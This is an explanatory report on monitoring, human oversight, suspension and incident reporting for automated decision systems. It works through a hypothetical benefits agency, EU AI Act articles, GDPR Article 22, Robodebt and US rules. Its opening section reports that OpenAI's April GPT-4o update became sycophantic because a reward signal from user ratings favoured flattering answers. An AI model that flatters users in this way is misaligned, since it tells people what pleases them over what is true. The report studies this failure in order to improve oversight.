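OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

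A simple calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w, each answer's total is

(1 − w) × main score + w × rating score

The frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63 when w = 0.1, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 when w = 0.4. The order changes at w = 1/3, even though the answers and their scores are the same.

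OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. They included no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same preference for agreeable answers that had helped to shape the model may also have helped to get it approved.

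User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it had clearly identified the fault by monitoring early use, including feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

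The benefits agency could make a similar mistake if the company retrained the system on appeals alone. A successful appeal almost always turns a refusal into a grant, so nearly every correction would teach the system to grant more often. After several rounds, it might pay many people who do not qualify. Corrections from randomly chosen files would include wrong grants as well as wrong refusals.

### Labels copied from the system

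A provider may train on contaminated data even if it doesn't use ratings or appeals. Many organisations record their staff's decisions and use them as labels, or correct answers, for training the next version of the system. But staff who see the system's answer first tend to agree with it, so some of the labels may be copies of the system's output.

Suppose handlers at the benefits agency approve every decision but correct only 50 of the system's 200 daily errors. Each day's records will contain 150 wrong decisions that a person approved. A new version trained on these records may learn to repeat the errors. Tests against the same records would hide the problem, because the old system would appear wrong in 0.5% of cases instead of 2%. A better system that decided those 150 cases correctly would be marked wrong on all of them.

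Rao and colleagues say that such feedback loops between people and AI are difficult to capture, and list this among the challenges of monitoring. One precaution is to record with each label whether the person had seen the system's answer, and to test new versions only on labels from people who had not. If the agency's reviewers judge their 200 daily files blind, they will produce about 50,000 such labels a year.

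### Human review as a legal right

European law gives people a right to have a person review some automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the UK's version of the article, which was very similar, as largely prohibiting such decisions. The EU version allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions, as one might for a benefits agency, must provide suitable safeguards.

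Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which makes review afterwards an alternative to approval beforehand. If a person plays a real part in each decision, the applicant has no right to a review under Article 22. This gives organisations a reason to add an approver who does very little. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

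The UK has moved further towards checking decisions after they are made. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law, and Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* dates the change to 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarises the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

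The Act keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, including health data. If the benefits agency's system used an applicant's disability to decide a claim, the agency would need either the applicant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a legal or contractual basis. When the police need to withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody complains.

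Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of most listed high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human approved the decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. But it entitles the person only to an explanation, and they may need to use another law to get the decision changed.

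It is unclear when people can start using this right, which is in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the later postponement to 2 December 2027 applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules it is hard to say who has the right.

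### Whether people use these rights

No regulator seems to publish a count of people who ask for human intervention under these laws, but the number is probably low. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that people often do not know when an organisation has used automated decision-making, and that unclear procedures and poor explanations can stop them from contesting the result. A low number would not show a lack of interest, since 91% of UK adults in a government survey had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

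Organisations may also not know that their decisions are automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who use automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that employers did not realise this, or that they should have safeguards. An employer who doesn't realise that software is rejecting candidates is unlikely to tell those candidates that they can ask for a person to intervene.

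American health insurance offers a rough comparison, although both people and software make its decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 private Medicare plans refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so appeals against the remaining refusals would probably have succeeded less often. But even at a quarter of the success rate, they would have at least partly overturned more than half a million further refusals.

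## From a detected problem to correction, suspension and incident reports

Once a reviewer or an applicant reports a fault, or an alarm signals one, someone has to limit the damage, confirm what went wrong, find the people affected, repair the system and decide when it may run normally again. Each step can fail even when monitoring has detected the fault.

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system went into service in January 2028. An update on Monday 6 March makes it read annual pay as monthly pay on one payslip format, which about 100 of the 10,000 daily applicants use. The system now refuses all of these applicants, including 60 who qualify for the benefit. It would have refused the other 40 anyway. Each day's sample includes about two of these 100 files. By the following Monday, the sixth working day, reviewers have overturned about six of the refusals, and an analyst notices that they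 share a payslip format and a software version.

### Containing the fault

If the analyst is only half sure that there is a fault, each day of further checks before acting means 30 wrong refusals on average. Holding back the 100 files so that staff can decide them takes 50 hours of work a day, at half an hour each. That seems worthwhile for income support, so the agency should hold the files first and then confirm the fault by comparing a dozen of them with the original payslips.

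The agency has 20 reviewers, who can decide 280 files a day between them. Its options differ enormously in how much work they create:

| Measure | Files a day for staff | Applicants left waiting each day |
|---|---|---|
| Hold files with the faulty payslip format | 100 | 0 |
| Hold all refusals | about 4,000 | about 3,700 |
| Stop the whole system | 10,000 | 9,720 |
| Restore the previous version | 0 | 0 |

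The agency can hold only the affected files because the analyst already knows which ones they are. If the agency knew only that refusals had risen, it would have to choose between a large backlog and more wrong refusals.

Restoring the previous version works only if the software company has kept it ready to run and it still fits the current rules. If parliament had lowered the income limit on 1 March, the old version would apply the old limit to everyone. Even a well-prepared provider needs time. For example, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

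The most common fallback in plans is a return to manual work, which is hardly feasible at this scale. Deciding 10,000 files a day by hand would take 714 people. An agency that automated to save staff no longer has them, and those who remain may have lost the skill. A more realistic plan would prioritize applicants, starting with those who have no other income, and allow provisional payments to people who have to wait. The agency's blind reviews also help, because they keep 20 people in practice.

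### Who may stop the system

The process can also stall because nobody has clear authority to suspend the system. The analyst tells a manager, the manager asks the software company, and the company replies that suspension is the agency's decision. Meanwhile, the system refuses another 60 eligible people a day.

One remedy is to let the manager on duty hold files or restore an earlier version at once, and to require a senior official to confirm or lift the measure within a day. A mistaken stop then does little harm, so the duty manager has less reason to hesitate. The power should not rest solely with someone whose performance is measured by the number of applications processed.

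The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks developers to divide up similar tasks, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also calls for the people responsible to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not cover benefits agencies, but the same division of tasks would suit one. The head of benefit decisions could own the risk and have the power to stop the system, the monitoring team could raise alarms, internal auditors could test whether the arrangement works, and the agency's board could oversee all of them.

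### Duties to suspend and to correct

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the agency, as deployer, to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. If the agency identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

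The word "risk" comes from EU product law, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The agency therefore does not have to stop a system with a normal error rate of 2% each time a reviewer finds a mistake. A fault that makes the system refuse everyone with a certain kind of payslip is much more likely to count as a risk.

Article 26 does not specify whether an agency may suspend only part of a system. Read literally, it would require the agency to stop all 10,000 daily decisions, making 9,720 applicants wait in order to protect 60. Holding only the affected files seems to serve the rule's purpose, since the remaining use no longer carries the risk. The agency would still be wise to tell the authority exactly what it has suspended.

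Under Article 20, if the software company, as the provider, has reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also inform its deployers, including other agencies that may have installed the same update without noticing a problem. If the system presents a risk, the company must also inform the authority and investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk.

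Articles 20 and 26, like the other duties for listed systems, apply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the July 2026 amendments, shows that systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launched its system in 2026 could therefore go without these duties for more than two years after December 2027.

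### Serious incidents and their deadlines

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

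Article 73 requires the provider to report such incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces the full text, which sets three deadlines:

| Incident | When to report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | Immediately after establishing a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident |
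| A death | Immediately after establishing or suspecting a causal link | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days after becoming aware |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The 15 days are a maximum, so a company that establishes the cause on day three cannot wait until day 15 to report it. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later, so it doesn't have to understand the fault before reporting it.

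After a report, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This could conflict with the quickest remedy, because restoring an earlier version may change the component that failed. But the article doesn't require the provider to wait for permission, so it can send the authorities a short message, save the faulty version and its logs, and then restore the earlier version.

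Not every incident goes to a national authority under these rules. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. When one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and a high-risk system based on it, it usually reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

It is also unclear whether anyone has to report yet. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but, as with the right to an explanation in Article 86, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later. A provider could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems to report on.

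### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November on its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists it among the documents the Commission planned to develop in 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

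The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets several vague terms. It counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as incidents or malfunctions, but these are reportable only if they lead to one of the listed harms. When a deployer must inform a provider "immediately", the draft takes this to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft is unfinished and leaves some examples blank.

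### Harm with an indirect cause

Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The incident can cause the harm indirectly, through a person's decision. In one example, an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a credit scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. The second example shows causation, but the harm may not be reportable because a single refused loan is hard to fit into any of the four categories.

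The draft excludes incidents that result from wrong, unexpected use or unexpected user errors. A provider might use this exception to blame a doctor who accepted a wrong result without checking it. But people in experiments accept wrong results this way so often that the error is hard to call unexpected.

Causation is harder to establish when only statistics reveal the harm. Suppose the faulty update wrongly refused 330 applicants, about three of whom would normally go to hospital in the following month. If nine do, the fault probably caused six of the admissions, but nobody can tell which six, so each admission has about a 67% chance of being due to the fault. If five people go to hospital, that chance is 40%. Numbers this small could also vary by chance.

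The draft's test accepts harms that would be "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred without the fault. A 67% chance would satisfy both phrases. A 40% chance is not more probable than not, but it might be a reasonable likelihood, which is the wording in Article 73. The two phrases therefore lead to different decisions in a case where the fault probably put two people in hospital. The Act's wording should prevail over a draft, and it favours reporting.

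### Rights violations that no single case shows

The draft reads the category of fundamental rights narrowly. Only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" would be reportable. Examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender and a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The agency, with its 200 ordinary errors a day, could generate a large number of them.

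But under the narrow reading, the duty to report also depends on someone comparing rates across groups, because the infringement is not visible otherwise. The 15-day limit starts only when the provider becomes aware of the infringement, so a company that never makes the comparison may never have anything to report, unless its customers or a regulator make it. The draft does not say how many people count as "large scale" or how large a difference between groups has to be.

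The amendments remove one obstacle to making the comparison. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias, so an agency can still choose not to make the comparison.

### Who hears about the fault, and when

By noon on Monday 13 March, when the duty manager puts the affected files on hold, the updated system has made 55,000 decisions. About 550 involved the misread payslip format, and 330 of those were wrong refusals.

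The agency doesn't yet have the facts to decide whether this is a serious incident. A misread payslip is not in itself discrimination, but if only a few cleaning companies use the format and their workers mostly come from one ethnic minority, the case looks more like the draft's examples. If an applicant went without medicine and ended up in hospital, the fault may have indirectly caused serious harm to health. The agency therefore needs to contact the households quickly, to pay them and to learn what happened.

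If the agency and the company both learn on that Monday of harm that makes the fault a serious incident, the timetable is as follows:

| When | Who informs whom | What about |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 March, morning | Analyst to duty manager | The six refusals with a shared format |
| The same day | Agency to company and authority | The risk, and which files the agency has held |
| Tuesday 14 March | Agency to company, then authority | The serious incident, at the latest under the draft's 24-hour reading |
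| As soon as the company has reason to think the system does not comply | Company to other agencies | The fault and the correction |
| Thursday 23 March | Company to authority | Latest date for a report if someone died |
| Tuesday 28 March | Company to authority | Latest date for a report on other harm to health |

If the company had sent the same update to agencies in three member states, and it had led to unlawful discrimination in all three, the incident might count as a widespread infringement. The report would then be due by Wednesday 15 March.

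### Which decisions to reopen

Staff should re-decide all 550 files that have the faulty format, including those of the 220 applicants who did not qualify, because nobody knows in advance which refusals were right. With 100 new files of the same kind arriving each day, 20 reviewers would need about three days.

The other 54,450 decisions also came from the updated version, which may have further faults. A random sample is a weak test for these. If reviewers read 300 of the files and found no misread payslips, up to 1% of the rest, or about 540 people, could still be affected. A better test is to run the previous version on the stored inputs and have staff read every case where the two versions disagree, though some of the disagreements will be random.

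The agency should also check a sample of files from before 6 March, in case the old version sometimes made the same mistake. Finally, it has to trace what other offices did because of its refusals. A city council that ended someone's housing support because the agency had refused them income support will not reverse that decision unless somebody tells it to.

Someone who did not work on the repair should approve the repaired version before it takes over. For the first week, staff could check every file in the affected format. If they find no misread payslips among those 500 files, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, and the agency can return to its usual sample.

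### Five years from warning to correction

Australia's Robodebt scheme drew early warnings but was corrected very late. Its central fault was income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then lived on benefits for six months with no earnings. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they seemed to have claimed benefits while earning.

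Australia's Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on. A pilot of the Robodebt scheme began in April 2015. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued to raise debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, five years after the legal advice.

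Estimates of the scheme's scale vary. The University of Sydney (2023) gives 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, while Mortgage Business gives A$1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Assuming the government issued debts at an even pace from July 2015, stopping at the end of 2016 would have prevented about two-thirds of the 794,000 debts, or more than 500,000.

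The main problem therefore arose after detection. The University of Sydney describes a breakdown of the checks on government, including failures by the ombudsman and "gaming" of administrative and judicial review. From 2017, tribunal members overturned individual debts because averaging could not prove them. An appeal could have led to a binding ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using averaging against other people. It treated each successful challenge as one person's case, although the same reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of people.

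Compensation took longer still. An initial class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered more evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, and the government will pay a further A$475 million. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each.

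## What regulation requires

The duties to suspend, correct and report begin once somebody finds a fault. Two other articles of the EU's AI Act cover how people are supposed to find faults. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its lifetime. Neither article settles whether checking decisions afterwards can count as oversight. The answer could determine whether the benefits agency needs 119 approvers or 20 reviewers.

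### What Article 14 fixes and what it leaves open

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The system must enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

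- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in a particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop

These abilities are the closest thing in the article to a fixed minimum. If the benefits agency had no means of reopening a refusal, or if only the software company's engineers could switch the system off, the system would probably not meet that minimum. But the article does not specify how many outputs a person must see, or how soon. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

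The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires only that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and awareness alone seems to achieve little. The word "effectively" could support a stricter test, such as an experiment with planted errors, but a provider might argue that a working override button is enough.

The phrase "in use" could cover the system's whole working life or only the moment when the agency uses the system to decide a claim. A reviewer who rereads yesterday's files is overseeing a system in use under the first meaning, but acts too late under the second. The wording favours the first meaning, since it refers to a period of use and to systems, not to individual outputs.

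### Two people for every face match

The Act explicitly requires human approval before action for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

A second verifier helps less than it might seem, because the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each would accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9%. But they compare the same two pictures, and the person in a false match usually resembles the person sought, so the true figure would lie between 9% and 30%. Requiring them to verify "separately" should at least prevent the second from adopting the first one's answer.

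EU or national law can lift the double check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, still bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Confirmation of the match by a single officer might be enough to comply. The police also generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the data.

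### Who chooses the form of oversight

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer may organise its own staff and resources, but only to implement the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. If the software company's instructions require a handler to approve every refusal, the agency can decide who does this and at what time of day, but it can't have someone review a sample of refusals the next morning instead.

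Providers have considerable influence over how much human checking their customers pay for, and they may set it for reasons that have little to do with how many errors it would catch. A provider that wants to sell its system as a way to save staff has a reason to ask for little checking, while one worried about liability has a reason to ask for a lot, because it can then blame the customer for any error that slips through.

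The deployer must also be able to prove that its arrangement exists. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight and lists better evidence: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion platform, asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a doctor saw before overriding an AI recommendation, and whether the doctor could still have intervened. The post is one user's opinion and has no legal force. But the minimum period for keeping logs is also six months, so a hospital might lawfully have deleted the evidence by then.

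Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use when they carry out their own duty to monitor the system. Financial institutions satisfy this duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Deployers of listed systems that make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people about the system's use. Otherwise, someone refused a benefit might not realize that software could be at fault.

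### The provider's monitoring system

Article 72 requires the provider to gather performance data "actively and systematically", so a company that only waits for complaints would not comply. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks and, where relevant, must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, if the benefits system receives income figures from a tax office's document reader, an update to the reader could cause errors that appear to come from the benefits system.

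The data must enable the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 14, so the provider has to check whether both the software and the human oversight still work. The article does not mention override rates or planted errors, but it is hard to see how a provider could evaluate oversight without such evidence. The agency holds most of it, and the provider has no clear right to demand it, as with other data on daily use.

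The provider must describe its approach in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. A plan for the benefits system might set out which weekly figures each agency will send, what rise in overrides triggers an investigation and who decides on a recall. Makers of regulated products such as medical devices can add the AI elements to an existing monitoring plan if it gives equivalent protection. Financial institutions have the same choice, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text, for systems that score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

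The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities, and Article 26 exempts the same data from what the police must pass on. There are good reasons to keep details of an investigation from a software company, but the company may then never learn how often officers rejected its face matches, or how often a match led them to the wrong person. In a country that has also lifted the double check, the police could act without a second verifier or the provider's analysis of the results. For searches of recorded footage, they must still send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, but the reports also leave out sensitive operational data.

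### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not amend Articles 14 and 26, but it changed the surrounding rules.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union said the change would let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. It will probably also make plans harder for authorities to compare. If three companies sell benefits systems and each defines an error differently, comparing their error rates will be of little use.

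The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The guidance on monitoring plans is therefore due only three months before the first of these dates.

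Article 72 is outside the postponed part of the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the monitoring duty as already in force for AI in regulated products. Article 111 suggests otherwise, because it exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, which includes every system on sale today. In practice, few if any providers seem to have to monitor under Article 72 before December 2027.

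Under the exemption, a company that lawfully sold one copy of a system before the relevant date may keep selling copies of the same model as long as the design stays the same. This can discourage companies from fixing faults. If customers discover that an exempt hiring system disadvantages older applicants, redesigning the model to fix the problem could bring the company under all the high-risk duties, which it would avoid by leaving the fault in place. Discrimination law would still apply, but someone would have to sue to enforce it.

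Another change requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the law on regulated products already gives equal or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply in full. The requirements it may limit include Article 14, on human oversight, but not Article 72, on post-market monitoring. Human control of a future medical device could therefore be governed by its sector's own rules, while the AI Act's monitoring duty would still apply.

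The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI must now take measures to support AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems still need trained overseers, because Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee these systems to be competent.

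### Whether monitoring can count as oversight

A lawyer who wanted to let the benefits agency rely on later review could start with the rule on face recognition, which allows no action "unless" two people have verified the match. The legislators wrote nothing similar for benefits, loans or jobs, which suggests that they didn't intend a person to approve every decision in those areas. Article 14 also refers to reversing an output, which usually happens after it has taken effect. If measures only have to be commensurate with the risk, reviewing a daily sample could be enough for decisions that do little harm and are easy to correct.

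Under a stricter reading of the EU AI Act, monitoring can't replace oversight, because oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks and overseers must be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation". A reviewer who sees 2% of the files can't do that for the other 98%. The Act's structure also supports this reading, since a separate article covers monitoring and makes it a way to check compliance with the Act's requirements, including human oversight. If monitoring could replace oversight, the provider would have no oversight left to check.

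Official guidance leans toward the stricter reading but does not settle the question. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission describes human oversight as a prerequisite for compliance. That means some oversight is required, but it does not specify what form. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements themselves and acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court has had no occasion to rule on these duties because they have not yet taken effect.

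The stricter lawyer seems right about Article 72. A provider that analyses performance data does not enable anyone at the agency to overturn a refusal, so its monitoring can add to oversight but not replace it. But the agency's own later review, by people who can reverse decisions and stop the system, might be the oversight that Article 14 requires. The objection about the unseen 98% is too broad, because it implies that a person must look at every output of every high-risk system. The special rule for face recognition would then add only the requirement for a second person. That is possible, but legislators would probably have stated such a large general duty explicitly.

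How much later review the Act permits would then depend on whether the agency can correct an error before it does lasting harm, which is close to Wojdyło's interpretation. The agency could probably review only a sample of its grants, but this would be harder to justify for refusals. If handlers approved only the roughly 4,000 daily refusals, at five minutes each, the agency would need about 48 handlers instead of 119.

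### Spain's guide and the draft European standard

Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a stricter view. Its non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when the system takes many. It describes review after the fact as "not particularly recommended" for such systems because the effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. The guide is one of a set based on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test programme, with twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies.

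One of the guide's two invented examples closely resembles the benefits agency. In it, a system analyses families' applications for aid and proposes an amount, and a public official validates each proposal against the family's economic and social information. The guide chooses approval because the decision has serious effects and nobody needs it immediately. But it doesn't estimate the staff required, and its introduction says human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

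The other example is an insulin pump, for which a doctor must approve each proposed dose before the patient refills the device. This could work for occasional prescription changes. But automated pumps already on sale adjust the flow of insulin about every five minutes, so no doctor could approve each adjustment, and a rule that always preferred approval would exclude these devices. Their safety has to come from limits on the dose, alarms and the patient's ability to switch to manual control.

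AESIA's guide is more useful on how to make oversight work. AESIA wants a way to shut the system down immediately, a plan for keeping the service going without it, and a record of what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. Officials should also see how accurate the system has been and whether it treats similar families alike. Families who are refused should be told why and what would have to change for them to qualify.

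It also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as a benefit amount that doesn't fit a family's income, to test whether its overseers notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because someone could act on a planted error in live use. That caution makes sense for insulin. But the benefits agency can safely mix fictitious applications with real ones if it blocks the payments. This is probably a better test, since people who know they are in an exercise may look harder.

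The guide ends with a list of 32 pieces of documentation, from risk management requirements to instructions for stopping the system. The list includes a manual describing the forced error mode, but not the results of using it. An agency could therefore have every document and still not know how many errors its officials catch. AESIA covers monitoring separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AESIA's specialised technical guides* summarises a guide on the post-market monitoring plan, and AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* has a section on documenting the monitoring system.

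A harmonised European standard would carry more legal weight than a national guide. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The relevant draft for Article 14 is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The software company would probably have to show how its screens, logs and stop control support the agency's overseers, and test that they do. But following a draft doesn't create a presumption of compliance, and AESIA still listed prEN 18229-1 as under development in December 2025.

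### Federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but the White House has set rules for the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to comply with its minimum practices. The practices apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A federal system for deciding benefit claims would be one example.

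The memorandum treats monitoring, human oversight and feedback as separate practices. Agencies must test a high-impact system and have people review it periodically, where feasible, to detect harmful effects as well as changes in the system, its data or its context of use. They must also provide human oversight suitable for the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Where appropriate, they consult users and the public and take their feedback into account. The other practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, training for operators, and human review and appeal for the people affected.

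Like the AI Act, M-25-21 requires both oversight and monitoring but does not require a human to approve each decision. It goes further on feedback, since the AI Act places no general duty on deployers to ask users or the public for their views. It also calls for the agency that runs a system to conduct periodic human reviews, which avoids the problem of splitting the duty and the data between two organisations.

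The weakness of OMB memorandum M-25-21 is enforcement. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB, which is part of the same government. A president can also replace the memorandum without asking Congress, and M-25-21 itself replaced one that was about a year old.

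### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA decides whether AI medical devices may be sold. For most devices, manufacturers get clearance by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, and they rarely have to show that patients do better. Only three of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes. For nearly all of the 1,357, any evidence of benefit or harm to patients would have to come from use after clearance.

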